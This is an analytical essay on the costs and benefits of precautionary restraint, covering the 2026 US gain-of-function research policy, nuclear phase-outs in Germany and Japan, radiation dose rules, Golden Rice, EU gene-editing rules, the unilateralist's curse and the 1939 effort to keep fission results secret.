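The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. Most published scientific evidence points toward infection from animals, and an expert group convened by the World Health Organization came to the same view in June 2025. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided information the group requested. The CIA had concluded with low confidence in January 2025 that an accident was more likely.

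The Wuhan Institute of Virology had used NIH money to study coronaviruses, and scientists disagree about whether any of its experiments counted as gain-of-function research. NIH's leaders privately discussed the possibility of a laboratory accident in early 2020, but the public learned of those discussions only after a lawsuit forced their release more than a year later. Some critics saw a cover-up. By 2021 the dispute among specialists had become partisan, and members of Congress proposed taking decisions about such research away from NIH. GAO, the US government's audit office, lists bills from February and March 2025 that would have banned some grants or created an independent board to approve them.

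The uncertainty about how COVID-19 began should have only a modest effect on the risk estimates. A laboratory origin would be strong evidence that a lab accident can cause a pandemic, but the earlier laboratory infections and the CDC's mistakes would be just as worrying if the virus came from a market. Scientists who judge the research only by what happened in Wuhan therefore give too much weight to a question they may never be able to answer.

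### The American ban of 2026

On 5 May 2025, the day before NIH had planned to begin using the 2024 rules, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the rules. NIH began identifying projects to terminate or suspend, as it set out that June in *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025). The government released the replacement rules, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July, more than ten months late.

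The US Government's new policy covers work on a biological agent that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and could lead to any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- weakening useful immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist prevention or treatment, or helping it escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
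- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The requirement of serious consequences is essential because many ordinary experiments meet the rest of the definition. For instance, adapting a human virus to mice changes which hosts it can infect but may make the virus less dangerous to people.

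Research is "dangerous", and ineligible for federal money, if it seeks or achieves one of these outcomes or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. Research that only "could potentially" lead to one counts as "potential" dangerous research, and an agency may fund it after a review. The policy does not define "substantial risk", although whether a project is banned or reviewed can depend on how officials interpret the phrase. Under a footnote, officials should also weigh a project's possible contribution to medical treatments against its possible harm. Applying the ban therefore still requires the kind of judgement that Gryphon found difficult.

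For potential dangerous research, the steps are as follows:

1. The lead scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution compare the risks and benefits and submit a plan for reducing the risks.
2. The funding agency sends the plan to a single independent body, which serves the whole government.
3. The independent body makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. It has 30 days in an urgent case, such as a declared public health emergency.
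4. If the agency funds the project, the institution checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

If a project turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise or report such work can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The independent body may audit up to 25% of scientists' declarations that their work falls outside the rules.

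This arrangement corrects some faults of the 2017 system by setting a deadline and letting a body outside the scientist's institution check for projects that nobody referred. But the funding agencies set up that body, and they make the final decision on reviewable projects. Reason notes that biosafety advocates would prefer oversight outside the department that funds the research, which would require an act of Congress. The penalty may also discourage useful work. A university that could lose all its federal life-science money for five years has good reason to reject a borderline project, even one the government would have approved.

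The policy does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. Otherwise, using software to design a new virus falls under the policy only when a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will instead monitor developments in AI and biology. The exemption spares much harmless modelling, but a dangerous design could be public before anyone proposes to make the virus.

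Privately funded work is a larger gap. The ban applies to federal money, and the government acknowledges that it needs further legislation to stop everyone in the United States from doing dangerous research. Universities that receive federal money must identify and report privately funded work of this kind each year, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. A company with no federal funding does not have to report its work, although ignoring the recommended procedures could make it ineligible for federal money later.

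### Reactions, and what has happened since

NIH director Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, praised the ban as the first explicit government-wide prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. He also promised independent assessment of projects that might make pathogens more harmful.

Lipsitch, who had argued for stricter controls for more than a decade, was less enthusiastic. He thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). His doubt is especially significant because he supports the policy's purpose. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. She had earlier argued that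 policymakers worry too much about laboratories and too little about the viruses constantly evolving in nature.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports oversight but objects to the breadth of the rules. ASM (2026) warned that shutting down several of the categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should spend more on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. ASM has an interest in the outcome because it represents the scientists whose grants are at stake, but the suspensions of 2025 also gave it a specific reason for concern. In a letter that July on behalf of 40 organisations, ASM (2025) complained that NIH had stopped dozens of grants, including funding for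 tuberculosis experiments of a kind that scientists had performed safely for more than 40 years.

The government replies that the policy does not forbid the development of essential medical products. That assurance helps a vaccine already in development more than an early experiment whose medical use nobody can yet demonstrate. Much will depend on the detailed guidance, for which the policy sets two deadlines. One passage gives agencies 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027.

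In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing its guidelines on recombinant DNA with a policy covering all biohazards, and in November it published guidance on buying synthetic DNA. But in late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed no NIH guidance on dangerous gain-of-function research. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous must stay on hold until that guidance exists. Some scientists have therefore waited well over a year for the start of a review that should take 90 days.

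## What has holding a technology back cost? Nuclear power and modified crops

Nobody can count the treatments that American virologists might have found while they waited for new guidance. Nuclear power is a better test of the claim that restraint has unseen victims. When a government closes a reactor, researchers can see which power stations run in its place and estimate how many people die from the extra pollution. (These estimates leave out the link between reactors and nuclear weapons, which is a separate reason for restraint.)

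### How deadly is nuclear power?

Researchers often compare energy sources by the deaths they cause per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data, a research group in Oxford, gives these figures for accidents and air pollution combined:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
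| Nuclear | 0.03 |

The fossil-fuel figures come from Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson's 2007 study of European power stations. They are probably too high for a modern plant with good filters and too low for a dirty one in a crowded country.

The nuclear figure depends mainly on how many people died because of the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours in total, so every 10,000 deaths adds 0.1 to the rate. Estimates for Chernobyl vary enormously:

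- About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months.
- A 2005 report by UN agencies projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 or so people with the highest exposure.
- Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065.
- Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, writing for a Green member of the European Parliament, projected 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide.

The higher estimates include millions of people who each received a tiny dose, and they assume that even tiny doses cause some cancers. Nobody can check them by counting cases because, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, the extra cancers are mostly undetectable against the ordinary cancer rate. Only thyroid cancer rose visibly, in the worst-affected regions, and it kills just 1% to 2% of those who get it. Even if Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, coal is about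 40 times as deadly as nuclear power, and gas more than four times.

The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident. More than 2,300 people in the prefecture, many of them old and frail, died from the hardships of evacuation and displacement. Some had fled the tsunami, but others had left because of the radiation, so precaution caused some of these deaths.

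Nuclear power has also prevented deaths by replacing coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. *What if Chernobyl had been a coal-burning power plant?* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2026) compares the accident with an imaginary Soviet coal plant producing the same electricity from 1977 to 2023, and concludes that the coal plant would have killed far more people. The paper's publisher, the Anthropocene Institute, supports nuclear power, but the comparison agrees with the general death rates for coal and nuclear power.

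A future accident near a large city could be worse than Chernobyl. But for nuclear power to become as deadly as coal was in the 2007 study, accidents that each killed 100,000 people would have to happen about 25 times as often as Chernobyl-scale accidents have so far.

### Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants

After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the others. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The working paper estimated the social cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from about 1,100 deaths a year caused by air pollution.

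The journal version, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, which is entirely below the earlier figure. A lower cost can reflect fewer deaths or a lower monetary value for each death, so the figure of 1,100 deaths can't simply be scaled down to match. Most of the cost still comes from air pollution.

A rough calculation shows how costly an accident would have to be to justify closing the reactors. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, closing ten reactors prevents one such accident every 1,000 years. The closures would therefore be worth €3 billion a year only if each accident they prevented would have cost €3 trillion. Japan's government estimates that Fukushima cost a little over ¥20 trillion, which is less than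 €200 billion. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

The main weakness of the German estimate is that it assumes little else would have been different if the plants had stayed open. Germany was also building wind and solar power very quickly. If the phase-out increased political support for that programme, it should be credited with some of the cleaner air that followed. Such an increase would follow from Stirling's argument that holding back one technology helps another. In the years that Jarvis and colleagues studied, however, much of the benefit went to coal.

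Germany could have avoided much of the harm by closing coal plants before nuclear plants. On this evidence, its mistake was partly the order in which it closed them, as advocates of steering would expect.

### Japan's cold homes

Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the accident, and its power companies replaced them with imported coal, oil and gas. Fossil fuels' share of electricity generation rose from 62% to 88% in four years. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, looked for deaths from a less obvious cause than pollution, the higher price of heating. They used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities:

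1. **Prices.** Electricity prices rose most in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014 they rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, but by only 15% in Chugoku, where nuclear power had supplied 3% of electricity.
2. **Use.** Households used about 3% less electricity for every 10% rise in price, and they cut back more in winter than in summer.
3. **Deaths.** Each extra hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.03%. A 10% rise in electricity prices made this effect about a third larger.

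Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher prices led to at least 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate would mean more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. By comparison, an earlier study had projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the version of the paper first circulated in 2019, concluded that applying the principle had done more harm than good. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that the deaths are evidence of an overlooked health benefit of nuclear power, although the text still argues that higher prices killed more people than the accident.

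The more modest claim is better, because the shutdown could not have saved anyone from an accident that had already happened. The proper comparison is between the deaths caused by higher electricity prices and the deaths the shutdown prevented by making another accident less likely. Neidell and colleagues do not estimate the deaths prevented. At the historical rate used above, Japan's 54 reactors would have had about a 2% chance of a major accident in four years, so the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented. But Japan had just learned that its reactors were poorly protected against tsunamis, and its risk could have been well above the world average.

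Including deaths from the evacuation would also change the comparison by raising the accident's toll from 130 (3% of 4,500) to about 2,400 (roughly half).

The estimate of 4,500 has other problems. Prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and oil was expensive at the time, so the shutdown did not cause the whole increase. Applying the urban death rate to the rest of the country is also risky, since people in smaller towns may heat their homes differently. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the pollution produced by the extra fossil fuels, so the total death toll could have been higher.

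In these estimates, people died because they could not afford, or chose not to pay for, enough heating. While inspectors checked the reactors, the government could have kept them closed and helped people pay their winter bills. That would have cost money, but it might have prevented many of the deaths.

### The reactors nobody built

The largest estimate concerns plants that never existed. In preliminary work, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, calculate that Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life. They reach this figure in three steps:

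1. After 1986, the number of operating reactors grew more slowly in the 34 countries that had ever had one. The average country added 0.301 fewer a year.
2. Over 38 years, this comes to 0.301 × 34 × 38 = 389 missing plants.
3. Satellite data from 2001 to 2020 show that the air in the nearest city became cleaner after a plant opened. Makarin and colleagues convert this into about 816,000 years of life saved per plant, and 389 × 816,000 is about 318 million.

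They warn readers not to take the result literally, and the slowdown is indeed hard to measure. The usual margin of error around 0.301 runs from about 0.05 to 0.55, which would mean about 70 to 710 missing reactors.

The calculation also seems to treat each reactor as a whole plant. The 0.301 is a number of reactors, but the estimate of cleaner air is for a plant, which often has two or more. If the average plant had two reactors, the loss would be about half as large.

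The most serious problem is the assumption that the earlier growth would have continued until 2024 without Chernobyl. In *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the estimate, the economist Alex Tabarrok says that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. But American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978 and had already cancelled dozens. Reactors often took ten years or more to build, so the number opening in the late 1980s depended mostly on decisions made in the 1970s. Comparing the years before and after 1986 attributes the effects of those decisions to Chernobyl.

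Estimates of what the world lost vary with their assumptions. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* estimates that continued ambitious construction of nuclear plants would have prevented 28.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions since 1991, or 3.1% of the total from energy. That is a large reduction, but not nearly enough to stop climate change.

Makarin and colleagues also found a harm that does not depend on assuming so many new plants would have been built. Democracies that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running for longer, and older reactors have more accidents. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Newer designs have safety systems that work by gravity or natural air flow, without an operator or a pump. Restricting new reactors can therefore leave people living near more dangerous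 ones.

### Did precaution stop construction?

Fear of accidents was one of several reasons reactor construction slowed. Another was that demand for electricity grew much less than planners had expected. According to Scientific American, the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1974 that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have met average demand. A utility that had planned for the higher figure had good reason to cancel a reactor even without any fear of accidents.

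Reactors were also expensive. By 2016 a new one in North America or Europe cost $6 billion to $12 billion. Regulation accounts for some of this. Makarin and colleagues describe how regulators often introduced new requirements while a plant was under construction, forcing builders to redo work. Delays add to the cost even when nothing has to be rebuilt. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 8%, a five-year delay adds about $2.3 billion in interest.

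In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues examined the rising costs of American reactors and found that regulation explained only part of the increase. Costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only some of that. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. These causes overlap, because changing rules can create more work for supervisors. But a builder with poor plans and inexperienced workers would have gone over budget even under much lighter rules.

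Experience abroad also suggests that high costs were avoidable. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared reactor construction costs in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States, more slowly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors. Many American utilities, by contrast, had ordered their own variations on reactor designs. Workers also lose skills when only a few plants are under construction, which can prolong a slowdown that began for other reasons.

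Companies that sold competing fuels stood to gain from public fear of nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other companies in the election cycle after Chernobyl. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began making many more speeches against nuclear power, while those sponsored by other unions did not. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil-fuel reserves were large.

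This is good evidence that some opposition to nuclear power came from competitors as well as from people worried about safety. It doesn't prove that the donations changed votes, since companies may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. Advocates of pressing ahead often say that regulation protects established companies, and here it protected the coal industry.

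Nobody has a reliable estimate of what share of the slowdown was due to precaution. If precaution caused a quarter of it, and the average plant had two reactors, the loss in Makarin and colleagues' calculation would fall from 318 million years of life to about 40 million. If Chernobyl kills 60,000 people, and each loses 15 years of life, the accident's toll is about 0.9 million years. So even if the calculated loss is far too high, restraint could still have done much more harm than the accident.

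### Is any dose of radiation safe?

Much of the cost of nuclear safety comes from trying to prevent small doses of radiation. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The calculation is:

extra cancer deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose.

American regulators measure dose in rem, and a typical estimate is a 0.05% risk of fatal cancer per rem. If 10,000 people each receive 10 rem, the model predicts 50 deaths. It also predicts 50 deaths if a million people each receive 0.1 rem, about a third of what an American receives from natural sources in a year. If doses below 1 rem were harmless, the second group would suffer no deaths, which is why estimates for Chernobyl differ so much.

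ALARA, the rule that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", follows from the same model. If every dose carries some risk, a plant should reduce doses even below the legal limit whenever it can do so at reasonable cost.

LNT is very hard to test at low doses. INWORKS, a study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, reported in 2023 that the death rate from solid cancers rose by about 0.5% per rem. Researchers would have to follow well over a million people to detect such a small difference between those who had received one rem and those who had received none. Slight differences in smoking between the two groups could hide the effect or create a false one.

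The evidence still favours the model somewhat. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) explains that INWORKS and the American Million Person Study both support a roughly linear relationship for some cancers, even at low doses. Nobody has established a dose below which the risk is zero. But cells can repair some DNA damage, and some researchers think low doses might even be beneficial, though the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found no compelling evidence for that theory in 2021.

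LNT is thus a reasonable assumption when the evidence is incomplete, but it does not determine how much money to spend on reducing a small risk. Under ALARA, that depends on what is "reasonably" achievable, and critics say that regulators and companies have often ignored this qualifier. The American Nuclear Society, whose members work in the field, complains in Zhang (2026), *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, that ALARA has become a practice of minimising doses, which can do more harm than good.

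### The American proposal to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA as part of a plan to speed up nuclear construction. His executive order said both lacked a sound scientific basis. The NRC's proposal, released on 1 July 2026, keeps LNT because no other model has enough support to replace it, but removes ALARA from the regulations.

In place of ALARA, the NRC wants a "graded approach" that requires more protection as doses rise. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, describe the main levels for workers:

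| Expected dose in a year | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.1 rem | Train workers in radiation safety |
| Above 0.5 rem | Monitor each worker's dose |
| Above 5 rem, the annual limit | Use a special procedure for planned work |

The first two are existing requirements. Below the annual limit, companies could compare the cost of further protection with its benefit, and the NRC suggests valuing each rem that one person avoids at $5,200. If each rem carries a 0.05% risk of fatal cancer, that comes to about $10 million per death prevented. A $100,000 shield would pass the test if it saved workers a combined 50 rem, at $2,000 per rem, but would fail if it saved only 10 rem, at $10,000 per rem.

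This gives ALARA the stopping point its critics say it lacks. It also resembles the European Commission's advice that precaution should be proportionate and not aim for zero risk. But the NRC could have kept ALARA and added the same test. It considered clarifying the rule but decided that this would probably not end the confusion.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the limits for workers and the public "are not changing" (McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The proposal would keep the basic limits at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, but it would make it easier for a worker to receive up to 10 rem in one year, as long as their five-year total stayed within 25 rem. Companies could also apply for higher public limits in particular cases.

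The proposal would raise the threshold for radioactive releases from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. Someone exposed at the new level for 70 years would receive 1.75 rem instead of 0.7, and by the NRC's own estimate, their extra risk of fatal cancer would rise from 0.04% to 0.09%. The risk to any one person would still be small, and few people would receive the maximum dose. Pappas (2026) also points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive more radiation than they do now.

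Specialists have mixed opinions of the change. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, sees no technical or practical reason for it. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports a graded approach but thinks employers should start monitoring individual workers at 0.1 rem. She also worries that companies might reward workers for accepting higher doses. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, agrees that people have misinterpreted ALARA but expects the financial benefit to be small.

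The NRC's figures support him. It expects the changes to save companies and regulators about $10.5 million a year nationwide, or about $630 million over 60 years. By comparison, two reactors in Georgia that opened in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion. If the NRC is right, ALARA explains very little of the cost of nuclear power. Companies designing new reactors may gain more than existing plants, since clearer rules could let them build with less shielding and get approval sooner.

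The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026, when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. Public comments closed on 31 August. The executive order gave the NRC 18 months to finish, until 23 November, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, without asking for public comment.

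### Golden Rice

Opponents of precaution often cite Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make them more likely to die of infections. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but no country approved Golden Rice for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021.

In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over roughly a decade because of the delay. Using a model of option value, they calculated that the Indian government could have justified waiting only if it believed approval would cost at least $199 million a year.

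Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready in the early 2000s, which is doubtful. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists did not announce one with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that these technical problems caused much of the delay. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, reported that it yielded less in trials than local varieties did. If farmers could not have grown a good version until 2010, about eight of the ten years in the estimate should not be attributed to regulation.

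The health benefit is also uncertain. Earlier trials suggested that vitamin A supplements reduce child deaths by about a quarter, but a trial of a million Indian children, published in 2013, found a reduction of only about 4%, which could have been due to chance. Governments can also provide supplements or add vitamin A to other foods, so the benefit of the rice depends on how many children those programmes miss.

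Strict rules and opposition did cause some of the delay to golden rice. Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, has complained that the rules made field trials hard to run and forced his team to choose one genetic version early, which meant repeating much of the work if that version turned out badly. Protesters also destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013. Nobody has convincingly separated the effect of the rules and opposition from that of the technical problems.

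Philippine courts have changed direction more than once on modified crops. In December 2015 the Supreme Court stopped field trials of an insect-resistant aubergine and struck down the rules for approving modified crops. It reversed the decision seven months later because the trials had already ended. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for the aubergine and Golden Rice. It cited the precautionary principle and a lack of scientific agreement about safety, and ordered a halt until government agencies could show that the crops were safe and that the law had been followed.

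Food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had already found no safety problem with eating the rice. The court was right to insist that agencies follow the law, and people who eat rice every day have a strong interest in careful testing. But a demand for scientific agreement is hard to meet when a few opponents can keep a dispute going. A fair inquiry would also compare the possible harm from the rice with the harm from vitamin A deficiency, as Steel's version of the precautionary principle requires.

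### Europe relaxes its rules for gene-edited plants

The European Union has regulated modified crops strictly for more than two decades, and its farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the same rules covered gene-edited plants, even when the change was small enough to have happened naturally.

The loss from this is hard to estimate. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that, on average, modified crops had raised yields by about 22% and reduced pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in poorer countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control pests, so Europe probably lost less than these average gains. European breeders also continued to improve crops by conventional methods, as Stirling would predict.

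On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved lighter rules for some gene-edited plants. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable* describes two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding will count as conventional once officials have checked them. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Any plant engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides will also need both, however small the change.

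Supporters include a coalition of 30 European farm and food organisations, which welcomed the end of more than eight years of negotiation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) say Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Some of their concerns, such as consumers' ability to avoid the plants and companies' control of patents, would remain even if every plant were safe.

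The new rules match risk better because they depend mainly on what has changed in the plant instead of how breeders changed it. But they will not apply until two years after they enter into force, so not before 2028. In 2010 the European Commission had already reviewed a decade of research by more than 400 groups and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. Europe will have taken almost two decades to bring its crop rules into line with that review, which shows that restrictions can become entrenched, as Collingridge said technologies do.

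## Does restraint hold when others can go ahead?

A country that gives up a useful technology loses its benefits even if other countries continue to use it. Opponents of restraint often argue that restraint therefore only leaves the technology to others. The strength of this objection depends partly on the kind of harm. If five equally careful laboratories keep the same dangerous virus and one of them stops, the risk of an accident falls by about a fifth, even if the other four continue. But if the danger is a method that anyone could misuse, one laboratory can make it available to everyone by publishing it, and the other four can only delay this by withholding it.

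### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories could each carry out a project that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even when no laboratory is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic one in effect decides for everyone.

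One laboratory's restraint does more to prevent a project when the others are also likely to hold back. If one of the five laboratories rules the project out, the chance that any of them carries it out falls from 41% to 34%. If the other four each had a 50% chance of proceeding, the same decision would lower the chance only from 94.4% to 93.8%.

These figures hold only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Scientists read the same papers and may make the same mistakes, which would bring the 41% closer to 10%. Competition raises the figure, because a laboratory that fears losing a race has a reason to judge the project safe.

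Bostrom and colleagues suggest that laboratories share their evidence before deciding, although this is awkward when the evidence is itself dangerous. They also suggest that each laboratory allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, someone acting alone should proceed whenever the project's estimated value is above zero, but someone in a group of four should proceed only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse does not affect every group.

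Another remedy is to have the five laboratories vote. The harmful project then goes ahead only if at least three of them make the same mistake, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening. Requiring everyone's consent would be safer still, but it would also block many good projects. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good project, at least one will veto it 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of them, which counts against their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have been outvoted by the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this point to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that scholars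 in the past were probably too deferential, so the curse may have offset a deference that is now much weaker.

The historical record is also a poor guide to mistakes that nobody can undo. Releasing an engineered organism is more like what Thomas Austin did in 1859, when he released a few rabbits in Australia because he thought they "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

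### Physicists try to keep a secret

In 1939, after learning that uranium nuclei could split, Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing research that might lead to a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

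*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, describes how close Szilard came to getting physicists to delay publication. Under the plan, scientists would still send papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Fermi agreed to accept the majority's wishes, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. A group in Washington promised to cooperate. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubting that the secret could be kept.

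Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French team, refused to join the agreement. He believed in open science, and his team expected others to break it and feared losing credit and research money. Because of a mistaken news release, they also thought Americans had already announced an important result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, likewise attributes the refusal to an American letter already in print.

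The French team's refusal was enough to defeat the plan to withhold fission results. On 22 April 1939 the team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, the particles needed to keep a chain reaction going. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

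Secrecy worked better after the war began. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for reactors. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a committee to check American papers on fission before publication. In mid-June two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery related to Turner's, and the protests that followed helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled publication across the whole field, without government help. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Germany also spent far less on its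 project than the United States did.

The lack of published research was itself a clue that secret work was under way. TIME reported that so little new research was free of secrecy that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed in 1942 that nuclear articles had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

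Stalin had other warnings besides Flerov's letter. According to the archive that holds a later letter from Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, Soviet scientists and intelligence reports both prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Secrecy probably hindered Germany, but it could not stop the Soviet Union, which had good spies.

### From guarding ideas to guarding materials

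Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that after World War II, many scientists from the American bomb project argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They thought Soviet scientists could discover the same facts for themselves, so secrecy would gain little time.

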